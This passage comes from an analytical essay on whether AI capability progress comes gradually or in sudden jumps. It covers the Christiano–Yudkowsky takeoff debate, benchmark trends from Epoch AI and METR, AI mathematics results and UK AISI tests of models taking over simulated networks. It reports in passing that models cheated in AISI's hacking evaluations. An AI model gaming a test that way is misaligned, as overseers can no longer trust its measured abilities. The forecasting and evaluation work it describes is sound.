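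Christiano wanted to know how fast the measure had been improving and how many people had been trying to improve it. The record for learning from so little play belonged to SPR, a method from a much smaller academic group, and MuZero had never held it. He guessed that MuZero was twice as efficient as the best method of the year before, which was perhaps four times as efficient as the one before that. He didn't find successive gains of four, two and four times remarkable. He also thought that just combining SPR's predictions with MuZero's search would have beaten the record, and that academics hadn't done so because the search was hard to implement.

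Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse" a large jump here. If two years of neglect was a good enough excuse, he said, then the last step to AGI might also come from a line of research neglected for two years. Christiano answered that his view had never ruled out jumps, but made them less likely the more people worked directly on the measure. If DeepMind had put as much work into this measure as the new team did and made little progress, he would have given a similar project only a 10 to 20 percent chance of a big gain.

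The AI researcher Richard Ngo then raised a harder problem. DeepMind believed that learning from less data was important for AGI and that Atari was a useful place to measure progress. If it still neglected learning Atari games from less data, then leading laboratories can overlook improvements that matter to them. Christiano replied that one can pose many problems about Atari, and he put the chance that DeepMind would find this one uninteresting at about 50 percent.

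Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, soon asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the company had tried the main idea before it was focusing on data efficiency. The idea hadn't helped then, so they ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published a similar method that week, tested mostly on other games. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky hadn't dropped his claim when he saw Gwern's estimate. Yudkowsky explained that he had first imagined a gain of ten to a hundred times, and agreed that four times in two years was normal for software. Later that month he conceded a "Bayes point" to Christiano, though both were still unsure how large the gain was.

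Christiano's figures for the earlier gains were guesses, but an independent estimate was available to check them against. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compared published training curves and found that data efficiency on Atari had doubled about every 10 to 18 months. Gains of different sizes between MuZero in late 2019 and EfficientZero two years later would compare with that trend as follows.

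| Gain in data efficiency | Years of progress at the old rate | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 times | 2.8 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 500 times | 7.5 to 13.5 | 5.5 to 11.5 |

The last row comes from naively dividing the 200 million frames MuZero trained on by EfficientZero's 400,000. A gain that large might have passed the ten-year mark that AI Impacts uses for a substantial jump, but a fourfold gain is at most about a year ahead of trend.

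Christiano's sequence of four, two and four implies a doubling about every seven months. That is faster than Dorner found, so Christiano may have remembered past progress as slightly faster than it was. His conclusion still holds, but EfficientZero was therefore not a test of the neglect explanation, because there was no large jump for neglect to explain.

### Where does a field end?

DeepMind had worked on Atari for years, but few people had worked on learning Atari games in two hours. Christiano could call the area uncrowded by choosing the narrower description. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected in a discussion of the debate that one can nearly always find a narrower description that makes an area look uncrowded.

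Kosoy gave the Wright brothers as an example. Few people were trying to build heavier-than-air flying machines, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Small software companies sometimes beat large ones even though software is crowded, but one can always say that few people were working on the particular problem they solved. Kosoy also imagined a fast takeoff caused by an unforeseen "Technology X". A defender of Christiano could say afterwards that many people had worked on AI but few on Technology X, so the theory survived.

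Christiano's reply suggests a way to decide what counts as one field. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods at a task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. On this reading, a field includes all the methods people use for a task, so Technology X can't count as a separate field. The Wright brothers are not much of a counterexample either, because their first aeroplane did not do any job that people were already paying a lot for.

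Another participant argued, much as Hanson had, that jumps in narrow fields average out in broad ones. If a field has 100 equally important parts and one leaps ahead by 20 years, the whole field moves ahead by only about 0.2 years. Kosoy accepted the logic but asked how to decide which parts are important. If the part that jumped accounts for half the field's value, the whole field moves ahead by 10 years. The Manhattan Project might look small in an average over all military technology, yet it mattered far more than most of the other parts.

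The start-up example also leaves out the failures. One commenter proposed looking at what investors earn on all start-ups together. If start-ups returned 100 percent while the rest of the economy returned 5, investors would be overlooking something large. A return of 10 percent would look like an ordinary reward for risk. Kosoy answered that this shows only that progress is smooth on average, and that thousands of failed attempts to build AGI would not make the successful one any less abrupt. She is right about that, but the failures still matter for forecasting. Karnofsky wondered how anyone could give an AI jump more than a 5 percent chance without giving similar odds to every start-up with a plausible plan to transform its industry.

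Christiano also appealed to base rates, saying that if technologies like X were common, we should see them in solar panels, rockets and semiconductors too. Nuño Sempere's informal survey of 50 technologies found a plausible big discontinuity in 12 of them, or 24 percent. Shah thought 24 percent was a reasonable probability that a technology would jump at some point in its history. His estimate for AI was below 5 percent, partly because the field is already decades old and partly because the jump would have to come around human-level ability. Even the 24 percent depends on the choice of measure. Sempere listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type used in modern chips, but a commenter cited data showing that computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

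Kosoy's objection is good against explanations made after the result is known, but much weaker against a forecast that names the task and the people working on it in advance.

### What would count against each side?

Christiano said he would change his mind if big AI applications came from "clever insights in domains that aren't crowded". He wanted numbers for both how big the applications were and how crowded the domains were. For instance, he would have been truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper had proved crucial for making robots learn, because much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were working on that problem.

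He also ranked some fields from least to most crowded: EfficientZero's field, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021, and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than all of them. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. But he said a single clear counterexample would seriously challenge his view, even if it came from a field a few orders of magnitude smaller than transformative AI.

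Christiano expected investment in transformative AI to reach trillions of dollars, so a field a thousand times smaller would have billions. AI companies now spend far more than that on general-purpose models, so a big jump in those models from a cheap, little-known idea would count against him. In 2021, few fields had enough investment to provide such a test.

At the time, Yudkowsky found this frustrating. He said that whenever he suggested an event, he heard that the current world was too different from the conditions Christiano had in mind. When he asked about a small company overtaking Google in machine translation, Christiano said he would first need to know how many people Google had working on translation and how much money it made. This answer is reasonable for a view whose predictions depend on effort, but it means that somebody has to collect those figures before anyone can use the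 view to predict anything.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that if a jump on an unprofitable benchmark is weak evidence about transformative AI, then smooth progress on unprofitable benchmarks is weak evidence too. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually. That is true, but it doesn't justify counting records from small academic benchmarks as good evidence for his view when they are smooth and dismissing them as irrelevant when they jump.

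The threshold explanation has a similar problem. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to name events that would test his view, because on that view most of the future is unpredictable. Shah doubted that any bet could settle the matter in time, since the two men seemed to expect much the same things until the final transition. Yudkowsky did agree that, on his view, a single discovery was much more likely to cause sudden, huge improvements in automated programming or university-level mathematics. He added that his view did not require such jumps, so their absence would count against it only a little.

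Yudkowsky's most testable statement was about how often jumps happen. He said that most weeks look uneventful even in a world of abrupt progress, so Christiano would steadily gain a little credit and Yudkowsky would win back more "once every year or two". Suppose this means a clear jump every 18 months on average, and suppose Christiano expects one every ten years. Three years without a jump would then have a probability of about 14 percent on Yudkowsky's view and 74 percent on Christiano's, which favours Christiano by a factor of more than five. But they never agreed on what would count as a jump.

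Counting large jumps may not be enough, either. In the scenario Yudkowsky was drafting at the time, the decisive discovery looks like only a 20 percent improvement. It becomes dangerous because someone adapts it to make continual learning work for the first time in a much larger system. On an ordinary benchmark, the discovery would look like routine progress. So smooth benchmark results can show that jumps in measured performance are rare without ruling out the kind of threshold that worries him most.

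### A fair test

A fair test would define each task by what people want done, and would fix the tasks, the measure and which programs count before the results are known. The measure matters on the Atari benchmark, for example, because EfficientZero scored about 1,400 percent of human performance on one game, Breakout. Leaving out that game lowers its average from 190 to 142 percent and shrinks its lead over SPR from 2.7 times to about 2. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) avoids this distortion by averaging only the middle half of the scores. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, as the record holder, but compares its own program only with others that don't search ahead. Taking the record from that comparison would give a different trend.

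Both papers also compare scores after the same amount of play. To measure a jump in years, researchers would need to know how much play each method requires to reach the same score, and nobody had that figure for EfficientZero.

Next, someone would have to record the people, money and computing power that went into each task every year, and how much of these resources went toward improving the chosen measure. The figures must cover the period before any jump, because a famous success attracts money. They should also show how quickly spending was growing, since a sudden increase can itself cause a jump.

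If the neglect explanation is right, jumps should become smaller and rarer as effort rises. Testing this requires including many tasks where nothing jumped. Suppose neglected tasks have a 3 percent chance of a large jump each year. The chance in crowded tasks might be 0.3 percent if effort prevents jumps, but it would also be 3 percent if effort makes no difference.

| Crowded tasks observed | Chance of seeing no jump if effort prevents jumps | Chance of seeing no jump if it doesn't |
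|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks for 3 years | 96% | 63% |
| 20 tasks for 10 years | 55% | 0.2% |

The small study would hardly distinguish the two explanations even if every task improved smoothly. In the large study, finding no jumps would favour the neglect explanation by more than 200 to 1, while finding half a dozen would be very hard to reconcile with it.

Even a clear link between effort and smooth progress wouldn't show that effort causes the smoothness. Kosoy suggested that smooth progress may instead attract effort. A field with many small, profitable improvements draws a lot of people, because most competent researchers can find one. Fewer people join a field that depends on a few great insights, since most researchers there would achieve nothing. Crowded fields would then be smoother even if adding people never prevented jumps. If the route to AGI depended on one great insight, heavy spending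 would not make progress gradual.

Researchers could test the neglect explanation in fields where effort rose for reasons unrelated to how easy the problem was, such as a war, a change in government funding or a rich founder's personal interest. If jumps later became smaller there than in similar fields without the extra effort, the effort was probably the cause. Researchers could also follow a single field as it grows. In September 2021, Christiano said he expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field got bigger. Following one field avoids comparing very different fields, but jumps may also shrink because an older field has fewer big discoveries left, however many people work in it.

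Nobody seems to have run such a test. AI Impacts left the effect of effort as an open question in its historical survey. Dorner measured how fast data efficiency was improving, which is only one of the figures needed. Effort would probably be the hardest to measure, because companies rarely publish how many people work on a particular problem. In the argument over EfficientZero, the best evidence about DeepMind's effort came from a friend of one of the participants.

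## Do jumps still happen where effort is already heavy?

Since 2023, the broadest measures of AI ability have shown no sudden gain worth more than about two years of earlier progress, though they do show that progress has sped up at least once and perhaps twice. This mostly fits the neglect explanation, because general-purpose AI is now among the best-funded research in the world and several companies are trying to improve the same abilities. Mathematics is the hardest case for the neglect explanation, since AI went from school competitions to famous open problems in little more than a year.

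### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can track the general frontier for long. Models from 2023 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for today's models, and today's models get nearly everything right on tests from 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI explains in its introduction. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

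The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores at once, so a model rates highly if it does well on benchmarks where other capable models score poorly. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

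Epoch AI notes that on a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a rise from 45.3 to 65.5 percent on the company's coding benchmark, the largest it had recorded between consecutive frontier releases. Claude Fable 5 raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by less than one point.

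### The trend and the November record

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models from before reasoning training and another to those after it. Reasoning models learn by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The record rose by about 6 points a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and has risen by about 14 points a year since.

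| Date | Record holder | ECI | Trend for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | – |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 |

The largest gain, measured in years of earlier progress, came in the second half of 2024, when the record rose 12.7 points in six months. This would have taken about two years at the old rate, so models ended the year roughly a year and a half ahead of the old trend. That lead is much smaller than the ten or so years that Christiano estimated for Go.

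Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report its score of 174 and the previous record of 169, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set. The new score is at the upper edge of the range that Epoch AI's trend predicted, about 164 to 174. It is six points above the central line, or five months of progress. (Epoch AI changed its scoring method that month, but this moved scores by only about one point on average.)

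Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts both models at the top of the index, though neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on tasks from Epoch's actual work. The close timing, like that of the two Olympiad gold scores, suggests that AI labs are advancing together.

With the earlier illustrative figures, a crowded domain without a large jump should lower the probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 24 percent. The benchmarks should count together as one domain, not forty, because the same few models set the records on most of them.

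### Has the trend bent upwards?

A jump raises performance once without changing the later rate of progress, while a bend changes the rate. If Fable 5.2's extra six points were a one-off jump, models would stay five months ahead of the old schedule. If progress had instead doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, they would be a year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two. A bend can therefore matter far more than a jump, even though no single model breaks the trend by much.

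Reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and faster progress afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting them to early data and checking how well they predicted later data. The best overall was two separate lines, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper after it. On the current ECI data, the jump is about five points, or nine months of progress at the old rate. The steeper slope has added much more since. The old line would have reached about 146 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is more than four years ahead of it.

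Most of the gain came over the two years after reasoning training was introduced, as companies applied the method on a larger scale. So even if reasoning training was a missing piece, as a supporter of the threshold explanation could say, anyone watching had time to anticipate most of the gain.

The cause of the bend is also less certain than its size. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI was looking for a single moment when the rate changed, but acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual, so the exact date probably means little. Companies were also starting to use more computing power on each answer around the same time.

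The acceleration may not be fully general. Progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied, and all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

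Progress may have sped up a second time in late 2025. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining progress at Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

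A bend is hard to tell from a jump, even with the published points. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and suggests that Anthropic's larger Mythos models brought a substantial jump, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump with a milder bend also fits the points quite well.

The public record gives some support to a second bend. It rose about 27 points a year from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November. Measured from the previous record in April, the rate is 22, still well above 14. Both figures depend on Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues call "just one data point". A second bend seems more likely than not, but a few more releases could easily make it look much smaller.

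*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this bend. Faster growth in spending could otherwise have explained it without any new method. METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's own help with research. The neglect explanation is compatible with such a bend, because it predicts no large sudden steps but allows progress to speed up.

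### METR's time horizons

METR's own measure of progress is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

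Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons have historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. Annual growth in horizons has therefore risen from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

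That is a large change in the trend, but the individual steps have been fairly small. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for a jump to eight hours by August 2025, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning and trained much larger models. They did both, but no very large jump followed.

One of the most striking steps came in early 2026, when the time horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At the historical rate, this gain would have taken almost nine months, so Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even 66 hours would have put it only about two years ahead.

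The trend is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and steady progress could look like a jump while models pass through that range. This effect can't explain the recent acceleration, because GPT-5's horizon was already over two hours in August 2025.

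The newest figures are weak in a different way, because METR mostly had to estimate how long people would take on the longest tasks. They may also be a poor guide to messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks, at 80 percent reliability, are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

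GPT-6 Astra's performance without written reasoning is a better candidate for a recent jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher performance on tasks that need many mental steps in sequence. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. But these near-perfect scores make it hard to tell how far ahead of trend Astra is.

### Mathematics from the Olympiad to open problems

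After general language models won gold at the 2025 Olympiad, attention moved to harder tests. FrontierMath's top level, tier 4, contains some of the most difficult problems in any AI benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of less than 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, about 75 percent for GPT-5.5 and 88 percent for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 came out six and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then announced a score of 98 percent.

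On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model mostly received a single prompt per problem, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking compute". By the end of November, AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and shown that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

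AI mathematics was a fairly neglected domain when Christiano and Yudkowsky made their Olympiad bet in 2022; Christiano said that few people had invested in theorem proving. That changed when companies began to train reasoning models, because mathematical answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks shows the same pattern as the ECI, a one-off jump with reasoning models and a steeper slope afterwards. The break came when effort rose sharply and a new general method arrived, and this timing fits the neglect explanation.

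That explanation accounts less well for the most dramatic results, which came in 2026, after mathematics had become a crowded field. A threshold in the scoring can explain much of this, because a proof usually fails if any essential step is wrong. Small gains in the reliability of each step therefore make a large difference to long proofs. This table shows the chance of completing a proof if every step must be right and errors are independent.

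| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |

Real models can correct mistakes, so the numbers are only illustrative. They show how steady improvement can leave long proofs out of reach for years and then bring many within reach at about the same time.

The FrontierMath scores fit this account. On tier 4, Opus 4.5 scored under 10 percent and Fable 5 scored 88 percent. The ECI rose from 150.0 to 162.5 between the two models, which is less than a year of progress at the usual rate. The index's S-shaped curve, drawn through those two tier 4 scores with the first taken as 10 percent, predicts about 67 percent for GPT-5.5, which scored about 75. One intermediate model is a weak test, but the jump in tier 4 scores doesn't require a leap in general ability.

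OpenAI's model solved about 9 percent of the 4,000 open problems. If it had crossed a threshold that made research mathematics in general easy, it should have solved far more. Testing an earlier model on the same problems would show how sudden the improvement was. If the earlier model solved 200, that would suggest steady progress, but if it solved only two, the jump would be much harder to explain as a continuation of the trend. Published proofs aren't enough for this comparison because they don't include near misses.

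Some mathematical records did make large jumps. The matrix multiplication exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows as the grids get larger, so lower is better. Researchers had reduced it from about 2.376 in 1990 to about 2.371 in 2024. Andreas Maier's article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* reports that OpenAI published a method in October that reached 2.25 and a proof in November that no method can do better. At the pace from 1990 to 2024, the drop from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken nearly a thousand years.

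This is a far larger discontinuity than Go by AI Impacts' measure, partly because the earlier trend was almost flat. Generations of specialists had worked on the problem, but they were few and had tiny resources compared with an AI company. I would therefore call it a catch-up jump, in which a general method that had improved fairly steadily reached a field that had not yet benefited from it. Smooth progress at the general frontier evidently doesn't prevent very large jumps in particular fields.

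### Many small ideas or a few large ones?

Progress might be smooth because many small improvements average out. If so, progress in a crowded field should stay smooth as long as people keep finding such improvements. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for language models in their 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms had reduced the training computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000.

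Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models, one by one, to see how much each had contributed. Together these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated from other studies that the remaining innovations added less than another 10-fold. The total was therefore below 100-fold, which left most of the supposed 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Experiments with models of different sizes explained much of the efficiency gain. The transformer is the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, and its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with computing power. Many other innovations showed little such growth. Extrapolations from these results, together with estimates from the literature, account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

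So a single idea probably produced most of the gain, but the gain was spread over years rather than arriving in one enormous jump. Suppose a new design's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. When computing power grows a million-fold, the advantage grows 64-fold, but only over the years it takes people to build the larger computers. The transformer came early enough that its benefits were spread out in this way.

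The finding supports the point in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that an idea of this kind brings a larger jump the later someone has it. This is the best argument I know for expecting a jump at the general frontier despite heavy effort. Developers would probably still get some warning, since they normally test new designs on small models and would see the advantage grow with size. The study covers training efficiency up to 2023, and its largest figures are extrapolated from small experiments, so it doesn't show how common such ideas are.

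### How release timing creates public jumps

Outsiders see an AI company's progress only when it releases a model. Suppose a company's models improve steadily by 14 ECI points a year. The public would see steps of about 1.2 points if the company released a model every month, but a single step of 14 points if it released one a year, even though the models improved at the same rate.

The October mathematics release is an extreme case. Hundreds of results became public on one day, from a model that outside researchers could not use. Weaker versions of the model must have existed during training, but the public never saw how many problems they could solve.

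Conversely, if a company starts to publish every small improvement, a trend fitted to its releases may seem to accelerate simply because there are more data points. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in daily values between records, and still found the acceleration with reasoning models.

Internal data would settle more of these questions. METR's study of Anthropic included unreleased models, and dprkay thinks two pairs of scores on its graph each show an earlier and a later version of the same model. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. If dprkay is right, people inside the company saw progress in much smaller steps than its customers did.

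Secrecy matters more as progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, a company that keeps a model private for six months can surprise outsiders by about 7 points. At 28 points a year, it can surprise them by about 14, which is more than the public record rose in the second half of 2024.

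## Can dangerous abilities jump while general progress stays gradual?

Yes, and AI's hacking ability probably jumped this way in April 2026. Many kinds of harm require every step in a long series to succeed, so a modest improvement at each step can turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that often works. The result is a local discontinuity, a jump in one ability while general progress stays on trend.

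### Thirty steps that must all succeed

As with long mathematical proofs, an AI that gets each step right with probability p completes a 30-step task with probability p³⁰, if errors are independent.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.6 | 4% |
| 97% | 19.4 | 40% |
| 99% | 25.8 | 74% |

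A seemingly routine improvement in the success rate per step, from 90 to 97 percent, makes the whole task more than nine times as likely to succeed. The middle column rises much more evenly and shows progress even while complete successes are too rare to notice.

Success can also depend on a single missing skill, which is the threshold explanation applied to one task. An AI that does 29 steps of a 30-step task perfectly but always fails the other step never completes the task. Once it learns that step, it succeeds every time.

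An ability becomes dangerous sooner if an attacker can try repeatedly. Someone who can try 50 times with a 4 percent chance each time has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition helps the attacker less if a failed attempt alerts the victim.

### The debate over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about a similar question since 2022, when Wei and colleagues published "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models". As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they called an ability emergent if small models perform no better than chance at it and larger ones suddenly do much better. Their examples included multi-step reasoning. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, tests on small models would give no warning of them.

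Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from "the researcher's choice of metric" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60 percent of the time scores 0.6 percent, one at 80 percent scores 11 percent, and one at 95 percent scores 60 percent. If the test gave credit for each digit, the scores would rise steadily. Small tests make the jump look sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 0.6 percent will more often than not score zero on 100 questions.

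Newer work has not fully settled the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, models showed the ability only once their loss fell below a certain threshold, even when the researchers used continuous scores. Developers can track the loss, but they may not know where the threshold is until a model has passed it.

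Lu and colleagues attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the ability to learn from such examples as growing predictably. Average scores can also hide progress. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), larger models at first get better at easy questions and worse at hard ones on some tasks, so the average hardly changes until they improve at both.

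Another question in the survey is whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. The finer score is better for forecasting because it shows improvement earlier. But when harm depends on complete success, a jump in the pass-or-fail score reflects a real jump in danger. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason to think such jumps are more predictable, but little reason to think they are less dangerous.

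Some harms do come in degrees. An intruder who gets halfway through a company's network may already be able to steal something valuable. For those harms, a score that gives partial credit is also the better measure of danger.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

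In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, CAISI, gives later results.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Takeovers predicted from the average |
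|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 | 8 |

The last column assumes that all steps are equally hard. If so, Opus 4.6 got about 95.3 percent of steps right and Mythos Preview about 97.6 percent, so halving the error rate was roughly enough to go from no takeovers to three in ten. The predictions are all somewhat too high, probably because some steps are much harder than others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

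But the arithmetic of long tasks can't be the whole explanation, because scores on shorter, separate hacking tasks rose unusually fast too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

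AISI can't say exactly how far ahead they were, since both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, but a rough calculation is possible. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. If Mythos Preview could do the same with 12-hour tasks, the longest in the test, that would be five and a half doublings in a little over six months. At the faster rate, those doublings would have taken about 26 months. Mythos Preview would then have been about 20 months ahead of that trend, or about three years ahead of the slower one. The true lead could be larger, because the test ends at 12 hours, or smaller, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best hacking models of its time. It is probably well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

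The pace of progress in software generally changed much less. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it. This suggests that the jump was larger in hacking than in programming as a whole, although one model can't change such an average much.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived in the same month and did about as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts the success rate on expert-level tasks at 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. (AISI's own April post gives 73 percent for Mythos Preview.) No model had solved any expert-level task before April 2025. The best explanation for the network results is therefore fast general progress combined with a threshold in the task. The companies may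 also have trained their models more on hacking, which can't be determined from the scores.

There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. A month after the first test, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, chance alone could produce that difference, though the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before. Neither network has active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

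### HAWK

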